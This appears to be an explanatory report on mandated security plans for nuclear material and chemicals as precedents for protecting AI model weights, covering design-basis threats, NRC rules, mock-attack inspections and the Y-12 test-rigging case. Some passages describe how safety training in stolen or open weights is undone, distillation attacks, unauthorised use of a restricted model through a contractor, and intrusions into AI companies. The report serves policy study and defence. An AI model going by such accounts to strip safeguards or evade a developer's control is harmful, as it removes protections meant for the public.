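# Mandated security plans for nuclear material and dangerous chemicals as precedents for protecting AI model weights

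## What a security plan against theft is, and what AI weights have to do with it

A security plan is a document in which an operator states how it will protect its site or system. A regulator may hold the operator to it. Governments require such plans from companies whose property could do great harm if stolen. Nuclear licensees write them for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. From 2007 to July 2023, high-risk US chemical plants wrote them for toxic gases and the ingredients of explosives under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since placed related duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These developers have to protect the computer file that holds a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the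 model.

### Accidents and adversaries

Safety is protection against accidents, while security is protection against people who mean harm. If two locks on a vault fail independently, each on one day in a thousand, an engineer worried about accidents can multiply the two figures and expect both to fail together on one day in a million. That estimate doesn't hold for a thief who has bribed the locksmith and can open both locks on any day. Thieves study a site and target the part its defenders neglected, so a security planner can't rely on failure statistics and has to start from a description of an attacker. Safety and security can also conflict, for example when a fire officer wants doors that open easily from the inside and a guard doesn't.

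Writers on AI use "safety" more loosely, to cover a model's own behaviour and its misuse by customers as well as accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that twelve companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. It defines such a framework as one that contains safety or security measures. Protecting the weights from theft is only one part of it.

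Security covers protection against both theft and sabotage. A saboteur does the damage on the spot, for example by draining a reactor's coolant or opening a valve on a chlorine tank. A thief carries the material off to use elsewhere, so guards who fail to stop a thief getting in can still catch the thief leaving. For AI, sabotage would mean tampering with a model so that it misbehaves, or putting it out of service. Later sections draw on a study of weight security by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not sabotage.

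### The four parts of a plan regime

A system of mandated security plans can have four parts: a threat to plan against, a plan written by the operator, approval by a regulator, and inspection with penalties.

No private site can hold off an army, so someone has to decide how strong an attacker the operator must be able to defeat. In nuclear regulation, a government decides and writes a design-basis threat (DBT), an official description of the attackers. An operator choosing for itself would have reason to assume a weak attacker, and may also lack the information to choose well. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers do not have the classified threat intelligence that governments have. RAND adds that if one company's security team has an idiosyncratic view of the danger, the consequences may reach far beyond the company.

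The operator writes the plan because the operator knows the site. Writing the plan turns a general duty to be secure into specific promises that an outsider can check. For example, if a licensee promises that two people will be present whenever the vault is open, an inspector can check whether they are.

Approval means that a regulator reads the plan and can send it back. Without approval, the operator decides how strict the plan is. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, takes approval further than most proposals. It would let a developer train or release a model only after reasonably demonstrating safety, and one of the approvals would come before training, when the model has no trained weights to steal.

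Inspectors can check whether the site matches the written plan, and can also test whether the protection works. Penalties, from fines to an order to stop work, give the operator a reason to care about the result. A regime may lack any of these parts. For example, a framework that an AI company publishes voluntarily consists only of the plan.

The contents of a security plan depend on how the regulator words the standard. A prescriptive rule sets the means, such as a fence of a certain height or a camera at every door. Inspectors can check compliance easily, but the rule may suit one site badly, and it doesn't change as attackers learn. A performance-based rule sets the result and lets the operator choose the means. For example, it may require that guards and barriers together stop a described group of attackers before they get away with the material. Such a rule can fit very different sites,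 but it is harder to enforce because inspectors can't tell by looking at a fence whether it would hold. Under purely prescriptive rules, a plan is little more than a completed checklist. Under performance-based rules, it contains the operator's whole argument that the site is secure, and the regulator needs the expertise to judge that argument.

Most regimes also follow a graded approach, with stronger protection for more dangerous material. For example, a few kilograms of plutonium require armed guards, unlike a drum of natural uranium. AI companies' frameworks similarly match safeguards to a model's capabilities and risks, so a more dangerous model gets more of them. The grading has a weaker basis for AI models, though. How much plutonium makes a bomb is a matter of physics, but RAND describes assessing whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society as a nascent field.

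The hardest attacker to plan for is often the insider, someone with authorised access who steals or helps a thief. A fence won't stop a technician who is allowed through the gate and knows when the vault is open. Operators respond by checking employees' backgrounds, forbidding anyone to work alone near the material, and splitting access so that no single employee can complete a theft. AI developers face the same problem and have not solved it. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

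### What a thief gets with the weights

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights, which are numbers set by training. It does this through many layers of multiplication and addition, in an order fixed by its architecture, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are close to random at first, and the model is useless. Training searches for weights that give good answers, and the resulting weights encode nearly everything the model can do. *Certified Safe* says they amount to a single file, though RAND estimated the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 at terabytes.

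Training an AI model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words of output. Both models are long out of date, but the difference in cost explains why the weights are worth stealing. A thief avoids paying for the data, research and training, but still has to find machines that can run the model and work out its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

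A thief who runs the stolen weights on another computer also escapes the developer's control. Customers of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, send requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return answers. The developer can therefore filter requests and answers, keep logs, close an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once.

Other safeguards would be stolen along with the weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which changes the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many safeguards are in the weights. These safeguards do not last long against someone who has the file. Bengio and colleagues describe how malicious users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, retrain a model for harmful purposes, undo its earlier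 safety training or delete the code meant to block harmful uses. The same methods would work on stolen weights. A thief would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give a company reasons to deploy its models safely.

How much this matters depends on what the safeguards prevent. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief could use such a model without the safeguards. This differs from the usual data breach because the central worry is theft of the models themselves, not customers' personal details or chats, as the Israeli news site ynet explains in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

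The comparison between AI weights and plutonium rests on the work a thief can skip by stealing either one. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from spent fuel, which few organisations can build, but someone who steals the finished material needs neither. *Certified Safe* similarly calls access to a model's weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". In both cases, a government trying to stop a capability from spreading can concentrate on one object that is hard to make. RAND focused on weights rather than the other parts of an AI system for similar reasons. Training data often come from public sources, and an engineer can memorise an architecture. The weights are much bulkier, and most people who work with them do not need read access to the whole file.

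Chemicals that can be used to make explosives also resemble weights. They are ordinary, privately owned goods with many honest buyers, and the danger depends on who gets them. A frontier model is likewise a product, and its customers expect it to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply store the weights offline.

Both comparisons have limits. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, whereas a model's lead over its competitors is short. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. RAND points out that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any value. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could wipe out "potentially years of technological advantage". If the benchmark gap is a fair guide, that estimate looks too high for models already on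 sale. It is more plausible for models that a developer has not yet released, or for a thief who starts well behind the makers of open-weight models.

### Known thefts and near misses

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. There still appears to be none in early December 2026.

In 2024 RAND listed at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, as "irreversibly leaked." These were a language model from Meta, leaked in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024. Both leaks involved copies that the developers had already handed out. Meta had been sending its weights to researchers who applied for them, and the files soon turned up on the public internet. Mistral traced its leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Neither case involved a known break-in at the developer, so both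 are closer to the insider problem than to burglary. Someone who counts any breach of trust as theft could still fairly say that weights have already been stolen.

Several later incidents involved AI companies and something taken or used without permission, though not, as far as is publicly known, the weights:

- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).
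- In April 2026 Fortune (2026) passed on a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One of them was a third-party contractor, which helped them get in. They reportedly gained use of the model, which is not the same as having its weights.
- In September 2026 three US agencies said that six China-based AI firms had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The method, distillation, trains one model to imitate the answers of another. Headlines call this "model theft", but the original weights never leave the developer.

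Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers reports of one intrusion. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, published by CBS News in September 2026, describes another by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. Neither is a confirmed theft of weights, but both make it harder to attribute the clean record to good defences.

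According to Faisal's account of a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of weight protection, enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The report warned about what could happen and described no theft. The absence of a confirmed case is weaker evidence for weights than it would be for plutonium, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a stocktake would find nothing missing.

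This report draws on three precedents: the rules for American nuclear sites, which require mock attacks; the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), a 1980 treaty amended in 2005; and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which lapsed in July 2023. It compares them with the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

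## US nuclear licensees: security plans and the design-basis threat

The American rules for civilian nuclear sites have all four parts of a plan regime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, describes the attackers to guard against, approves each site's plans, inspects the site, and can fine the licensee or suspend its licence. Most of the rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 50 covers reactor licensing, Part 70 covers companies that hold plutonium or enriched uranium, and Part 73 covers protection against sabotage and theft.

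### The two design-basis threats

Part 73 begins with two design-basis threats, one for sabotage that would release radiation and one for theft of material usable in weapons. *Purpose and scope*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires licensees to expect an attack by violent assault, stealth or deception. The attackers may come as one group through one entrance, or as several groups and individuals through several. Licensees must assume that the attackers have military training, know which equipment or rooms to target, and are willing to kill or die. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and silenced automatic weapons, and may arrive by land or water. An insider may help them passively, by providing information, or actively, by opening doors, disabling alarms or joining the fight. Licensees must also expect an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

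The two lists are worded almost identically but apply to different sites. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the sabotage DBT generally applies to power reactors and "Category I" fuel plants, which hold the most dangerous material. The theft DBT generally applies only to those fuel plants. Some licensees, including research reactors that hold weapons-usable uranium, do not have to plan for vehicle bombs.

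The public text describes the kinds of attack but doesn't give the number of attackers, a full list of their weapons or the size of the bomb. The NRC withholds such details as "safeguards information", a class of sensitive but unclassified material that also includes the security plans and inspection results. An attacker who knew the details could bring more people or a bigger bomb, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the DBT is strict enough. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had difficulty calming public concern on this point.

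The public text gives even less detail about hackers. It mentions only "a cyber attack", without specifying the attacker's skills, tools or resources. If the NRC has a more detailed definition, it is in documents the agency withholds. The public text therefore doesn't give AI developers a ready-made description of someone who might steal weights.

### How much material counts

The strictest theft rules apply to sites with a "formula quantity" of strategic special nuclear material. This means plutonium, uranium-233, or the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. Licensees add up the grams with a formula in Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

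counted grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

A site with 5,000 weighted grams or more is in Category I. Each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 gets more weight because a bomb needs less of either material.

Suppose a plant holds 2,100 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,200 grams of plutonium. The plutonium counts as 3,000 grams, which brings the total to 5,100. Neither stock alone would put the plant in Category I, which requires 5,000 grams of uranium-235 or 2,000 grams of plutonium. If the plant shipped out 50 grams of plutonium, the total would fall to 4,975 and the plant would drop into Category II, where the rules are much lighter.

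Under section 73.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations, holders of a formula quantity must have a protection system designed against both DBTs. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor never reaches the threshold, because uranium enriched to less than 20 percent doesn't count toward it. Spent fuel contains plutonium, but Part 73 exempts it from the strictest theft rules while it is radioactive enough to give an unshielded person a metre away a deadly dose within hours.

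The theft DBT therefore matters mainly for a few plants that handle highly enriched uranium, such as those that make fuel for naval reactors. Most American experience with nuclear security plans comes from power reactors, where the main worry is sabotage, so that experience is a less direct precedent for protecting weights than the number of reactors would suggest.

### Four plans and what approval does

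An applicant for a licence to run a power reactor must submit four plans:

- The physical security plan describes the barriers, alarms, access controls and armed guards.
- The training and qualification plan describes how the licensee will select, train and equip the guards.
- The safeguards contingency plan sets out who does what during an attack.
- The cybersecurity plan covers the site's computers.

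The applicant writes these plans, but the NRC defines the threat they address. A contingency plan has to state the danger it is meant to counter, and Appendix C to Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations directs licensees to match that statement to the NRC's own.

Once the NRC approves a site's security plans, the licence requires the licensee to carry them out. Breaking a commitment in them is therefore a violation, even if no general regulation required that commitment. For example, if a plan puts three guards at a gate, the licensee can't drop to two just because the regulations don't require three.

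A licensee can still change its plans, but under section 50.54(p) of Part 50 it needs the NRC's approval in advance for any change that would make a plan less effective. It may make other changes without approval and report them afterwards. The NRC therefore does not have to review every small change, such as a new camera, but the licensee first judges whether a change weakens the plan. NRC inspectors can check that judgement later. They also check whether the site follows its plans, and use force-on-force exercises to test whether the plans would work.

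When the NRC strengthens the DBT, existing security plans can immediately become inadequate. The NRC issued a new DBT in April 2003 and required licensees to write new plans and put the improvements in place by 29 October 2004. GAO counted 103 reactors at 65 sites, and the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, estimated the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion, which works out to about $18 million a site. Eighteen months is fast for building work on that scale, but it is longer than the lead that the best closed AI models have over open-weight ones. If a weight-security regime took that long to respond to a new kind of attacker, the models it was meant to protect could lose most of what made them worth stealing before the upgrade was finished.

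### Detection, delay and response

The physical security plan has to show that guards can stop attackers in time. Planners compare two periods that start when the site detects the attackers: how long the remaining barriers will hold and how long the guards need to arrive.

In a hypothetical example, a thief has to get through a fence (60 seconds), a wall (120 seconds), a vault door (90 seconds) and a locked cage (60 seconds). The guards need 240 seconds from the alarm to get into position.

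| Where the site detects the thief | Barrier time left | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| On reaching the fence | 330 seconds | 90 seconds early |
| After the fence | 270 seconds | 30 seconds early |
| After the wall | 150 seconds | 90 seconds late |
| After the vault door | 60 seconds | 180 seconds late |

A barrier helps only if intruders reach it after they have been detected. If the first sensor is inside the wall, rebuilding the wall to hold for an hour would still leave the guards 90 seconds late. The licensee would do better to put a sensor on the fence, strengthen the vault door or station the guards closer.

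Sensors can also miss an intruder. Suppose the sensor at the fence catches 80 percent of intruders and a sensor at the wall catches 70 percent of those the first misses. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, so the guards should arrive in time in 94 percent of attempts. That figure no longer holds if an insider can disable both sensors, which is one reason the DBT includes active inside help.

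The NRC requires reactor sites to be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise an attack. Someone has to confirm that the alarm is real, and the guards have to arrive in time, block the attackers' path and win the fight. Winning depends on how many attackers there are, so the number assumed in the DBT, which is withheld, largely determines how many guards a site needs.

None of this works against an employee who takes a few grams at a time without setting off an alarm. Licensees rely on material accounting, the regular measurement of their stocks, to discover such losses.

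### The cybersecurity plan

Since 2009, section 73.54 has required power reactors to protect their computers against cyber attacks up to and including the DBT. The licensee first identifies the digital systems that affect safety, security or emergency response, then protects them with several layers of controls so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. Its security plan must also cover how staff will detect an attack, limit the damage, fix the weakness and restore the systems.

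Section 73.54 addresses a different problem from AI weight security, though it looks like the closest match. A reactor operator mainly fears that a hacker will send commands to the plant. The NRC's guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, therefore recommends one-way connections, which let the most sensitive networks send data out but let nothing in. An AI developer has nearly the reverse problem, because customers' requests have to reach the computers that hold the weights, and the weights must not leave. A developer could use section 73.54's method of analysis but would need a different network design from the one typical at reactors.

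Safeguards information is a closer equivalent to a weights file, since it too is data that a thief could copy. The current rules require licensees to store and process it on standalone computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rewrite of the security rules, calls these restrictions a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors. Under the proposal, staff could view the information from networked computers through a virtual desktop, which displays a document without storing it on the user's machine. The agency has thus found strict isolation hard to sustain even for a set of files much smaller and less frequently used than a model's weights.

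The record of cyber incidents provides little evidence of how well the plans work. Section 73.77 requires licensees to notify the NRC of certain cyber events, but the NRC reports that no licensee has ever done so under that section. Licensees have instead used the general channels for safety and security events, and the NRC now proposes to write that practice into its rules.

### Who decides how strong the attacker is

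The first DBT for reactors, in 1977, covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1993, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove into a nuclear plant site. The next year, the NRC expanded the DBT to include vehicles and vehicle bombs.

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public. Courts have held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what is adequate, but may do so for measures that go further, according to the history in the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals ruling. In 1994 the NRC classed protection against vehicle bombs as an extra measure and carried out a cost-benefit analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) described the post-2001 changes as redefining what adequate protection required, so cost should not have counted.

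After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued emergency orders, including a new DBT in April 2003. The exact figures are not public, but the NRC increased the assumed number of attackers, expanded their weapons and equipment, and raised the maximum size of the vehicle bomb. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed further changes that the NRC was then writing into its regulations, including multiple teams, boats, attackers willing to die, and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault.

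GAO examined how the NRC developed the 2003 DBT and called the process "generally logical and well defined". Trained staff used intelligence reports and a screening tool to judge which terrorist capabilities to include. They based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells worldwide. The NRC also assumed that if several cells attacked, as on 11 September, they would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

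GAO was more critical of what happened after the threat staff showed a draft to the nuclear industry. The industry objected to some of the weapons, which it considered too expensive to defend against or typical of a foreign enemy that the government should handle. The staff then left certain weapons out of its recommendations. NRC officials told GAO that the staff did so because of further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the objections. GAO concluded that the process nonetheless "created the appearance" that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the design-basis threat.

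The commissioners made further cuts, removing two weapons that their own staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what it is reasonable to expect of private guards, but objected that they had no stated criteria for this, which made their decisions harder to review. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

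GAO did not prove that industry pressure changed the DBT, and outsiders can't check because the details are secret. But GAO's account shows how cost can still affect the DBT. The law bars commissioners from leaving a threat out because it is expensive to stop. They can still leave it out on the grounds that a private company can't reasonably be expected to stop it, and expense may be much of the reason for that judgment.

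The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations at the time, but it did change the process. According to a later update from GAO, the threat branch must now give senior managers its first assessment before it has any responsibility for collecting feedback. Another branch evaluates the industry's comments first. This separates the question of what attackers can do from that of what companies should have to stop. Anyone writing a DBT for AI weights would face the same pressure, and it would probably be stronger, because the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge.

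### Aircraft and enemies of the United States

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the DBT and to consider twelve factors, including attacks from the air. The final rule of March 2007 covered most of the twelve and added cyber attacks, but left out aircraft. The NRC also rejected a petition from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group that wanted plants to build shields of steel beams and cables around key structures.

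The NRC's test was whether a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against an attack. Guards at a power plant can't shoot down an airliner, so the NRC left defense against airliners to other federal agencies, but it required licensees to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. Critics could cite studies that found the plants weren't designed to withstand a large jet and that, in the worst case, a crash might cause a meltdown. The NRC answered that its own studies of particular plants found that a crash was unlikely to damage the core and release dangerous amounts of radioactivity.

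Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued together with a local group from California and the state of New York. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit denied their petition, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. According to Courthouse News, the judges stressed that adequate protection does not mean absolute protection, so operators need not defend against "each and every" attack. The court could overturn the rule only if the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. Its decision therefore means that the NRC had given an acceptable reason for leaving out aircraft, but the judges did not find that the plants were safe from attacks from the air.

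An older rule also limits what reactor operators must defend against. Under Section 50.13, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to protect the site against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The rule dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida (Congressional Research Service, 2008). An appeals court upheld the policy the following year in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The argument for the policy was that no company could design a reactor to resist the full range of modern weapons, that national defence was the government's job, and that the whole country shared the risk of an enemy attack.

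The NRC reads the exemption narrowly. In 1994 the industry argued that the exemption ruled out the new requirements on vehicle bombs. The NRC disagreed, because building a vehicle barrier is far more practical than stopping a missile. It rejected a similar argument in 2007, explaining that the DBT covers a range of capabilities, regardless of who sends the attackers. On this reading, a licensee must be able to stop a small armed team within the DBT even if a foreign government sent it, but does not have to be able to stop an attack by an air force.

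Section 50.13 does not seem to cover fuel fabrication plants. It applies to "production or utilization" facilities, which in Part 50 mainly means reactors and plants that process irradiated fuel. A plant that makes fresh fuel from highly enriched uranium normally has its licence under Part 70 instead, and Part 73 lists the two kinds of site separately. This is a reading of the wording, and a court could disagree. The distinction may make little practical difference, because the NRC based the whole 2007 rule, including the theft DBT, on what private guards can reasonably be expected to stop. Category I fuel plants therefore benefit from a similar limit even if the exemption doesn't apply to them.

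This part of the precedent fits AI weights least well. In its 2026 proposal the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the DBT as focused on "threats posed by non-state actors", but the attackers whom AI developers are least able to stop work for governments. A government can detect a foreign bomber and send its air force to meet it, but a foreign intelligence service can attack a company's network with no public agency in the way. If a rule for AI weights left hostile states to the government, a government body would have to defend the company's systems, or the rule would not cover the most capable thieves.

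### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to overhaul its regulations. Security rules were to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. In February 2026, partly because of the order, the NRC dropped three planned rules on securing spent fuel and a future waste repository (Nuclear News, *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, 2026). In March it finished Part 53, a licensing framework for new types of reactor that includes graded security requirements (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*).

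The June 2026 proposal would change much more. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, listed the final rule as planned for 23 November 2026. But that schedule assumed the proposal would come out in February, and the NRC later extended the comment period. The NRC does not appear to have published a final rule by mid-November.

Sites would still have to defend against the DBT, but the NRC would remove many of the rules on how they do it. It would drop the current minimum of ten armed responders and let each licensee work out how many it needs. A site could rely partly on the police or other outside forces, or entirely on them if the NRC approved in advance. The NRC would also drop fixed rules on lighting and clear zones beside fences, arguing that modern sensors can do the same job. Guards would have fewer compulsory drills, and licensees would no longer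 have to review their security programmes every 24 months.

Some new reactors could avoid most physical security requirements. Their designers would look for "achievable target sets", combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers within the DBT could disable to cause a serious release of radioactivity. If a reactor had none, even without help from guards or operators, its licensee would be exempt from most of the main physical protection rule. The exemption is meant to reward companies for removing the danger through design. Rules on cybersecurity and access would still apply where relevant.

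The NRC would also replace the phrase "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the security rules. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice, although the new one sounds like a lower standard. Removing fixed requirements is likely to matter more than the change in wording.

Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defended the plan in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, saying that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear security, said in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection and that the aim was to save them money. Saving money is certainly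 one aim. The NRC expects the whole package, which also relaxes drug testing and other workplace rules, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry, but that estimate does not show whether the sites would become less secure.

The answer depends largely on how well the NRC can check how licensees use their new freedom. For example, to decide whether seven guards would be enough instead of ten, it has to examine the site's layout, how long its barriers would delay attackers, and the likely course of an attack. The NRC would inspect the changed measures at existing plants that adopted the new criteria, but it would still have to approve new applicants' plans in advance.

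But the NRC is also cutting back its inspections. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a programme that will use about half the previous resources, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. By 2028 the NRC will also stop leading mock attacks and instead observe those that licensees run, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Flexible rules and lighter inspection can each be reasonable, but together they leave the regulator relying heavily on the licensee's own account of its security. AI developers already write their own security frameworks, so a law on protecting model weights would change less if it followed the new nuclear model rather than the old one.

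The proposal would tighten one set of theft rules, the 1979 rules for Category II material. After 2001 the NRC ordered stronger protection at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material, but only research reactors had Category II licences, and the NRC arranged extra measures with them individually. Several companies now want to run new reactors on uranium enriched to just below 20 percent, which falls into Category II in large amounts. Under the proposal, sites with Category II material would have to detect a theft promptly, keep the material in a controlled area and be able to delay thieves trying to carry off a large quantity. The NRC could also add or remove requirements according to the risk at each site.

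## Mock attacks on nuclear sites and the 2012 Y-12 break-in

The NRC uses force-on-force exercises, in which a trained mock attack team takes on a site's real barriers and guards, to test whether the guards would defeat an attack. Approving a security plan and checking that the site matches it don't show this. After two decades of these exercises, the NRC reported in 2026 that they still reveal weaknesses its staff can't readily see in plans and other documents. For example, inspectors who watched exercises have advised sites on how guards should move and identify targets so that they don't shoot each other.

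### How an inspection runs

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to evaluate security with such exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design-basis threat as far as practicable. They cover nuclear power plants and the two Category I fuel plants, BWX Technologies in Virginia and Nuclear Fuel Services in Tennessee. The mock attackers act as saboteurs at the power plants, and as both saboteurs and thieves at the fuel plants.

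An inspection takes two visits. During the first, inspectors tour the site, study its written strategy and run tabletop drills on a model of the plant, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they devise attacks aimed at possible weak points. The mock attackers turn each attack into a detailed mission plan. The inspectors approve the plan and give it to the licensee, which needs it to prepare instructions for the controllers, who referee the exercise and keep it safe and under control. Some of the licensee's staff therefore know the plan of attack in advance.

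The second visit takes place two weeks after the first, and from 2027 the gap will be three weeks. The attackers use the time between visits to rehearse. The licensee can object to any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the DBT.

During the second visit, the licensee needs two guard forces, one to fight the mock attackers and one to keep protecting the plant. Both sides in the exercise fire blanks and wear laser equipment that registers hits. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach and simulate destroying a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool.

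The NRC has sorted the results into four categories. The 2024 figures come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for that year.

| Outcome | Meaning at a power plant | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed all of it | 0 | 2 |
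| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as a controller's mistake, obscured the result | 4 | 0 |

The NRC also cancelled three exercises in 2025, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding.

If an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the licensee puts temporary protection in place where necessary and works out a permanent fix. An ineffective exercise has also counted as an inspection finding, which the NRC grades by colour from green, the mildest, to red. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a green finding, which requires no further regulatory action once the licensee has corrected the problem. That is a light consequence for failing an exercise against attackers the site is legally required to be able to defeat. For more serious findings, the NRC can add inspections or order a plant to shut down.

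### Results since the 1990s

Nuclear plants used to fail these tests far more often. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested, or 47 percent, had failed to stop the mock attackers, according to Lyman (2026) in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. They failed even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC counted eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

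Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, agrees that security has improved significantly but says that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year. The NRC inspected 19 sites in 2024 and 18 in 2025. If that pace is typical, eight failures in eight years come to about five percent of inspected sites, the bottom of Lyman's range. The NRC also strengthened the DBT between the two periods, so the later guards did better against a stronger attacker. The exercises changed in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from testing.

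A few exercises reveal little about any single site. Suppose that a site's guards would lose one attack in five. One exercise would expose the weakness only 20 percent of the time, and two would expose it 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). In January 2026 the NRC cut the exercises it runs at each site from two to one and added a closer look at one that the licensee runs. Its staff wanted to go back to two, arguing in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that a single exercise might end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one narrow line of attack. The commissioners kept it at one.

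There is even less evidence on theft. The NRC inspected one fuel plant a year in 2024 and 2025, so at most four of the 71 exercises in those years tested a site's defences against theft.

### The guards who had seen the test

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. It belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), and contractors operate it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department. The NRC has no authority over it. DOE sets the security requirements for Y-12 and tests the guards itself.

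On 26 June 2003, the guards at Y-12 defeated four simulated attacks in a row. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of the four, so the site's federal manager became suspicious and asked the DOE Office of Inspector General to investigate. The office reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two participating guards had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected their actions or what they told others. But the simulations contained events that would reveal which attack was under way, and the office concluded that the results were unreliable.

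The office then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several of them described similar practices at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether to expect a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, the guards reportedly had about three weeks' warning.
- Guards took the batteries out of their laser gear or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so that it wouldn't register hits.
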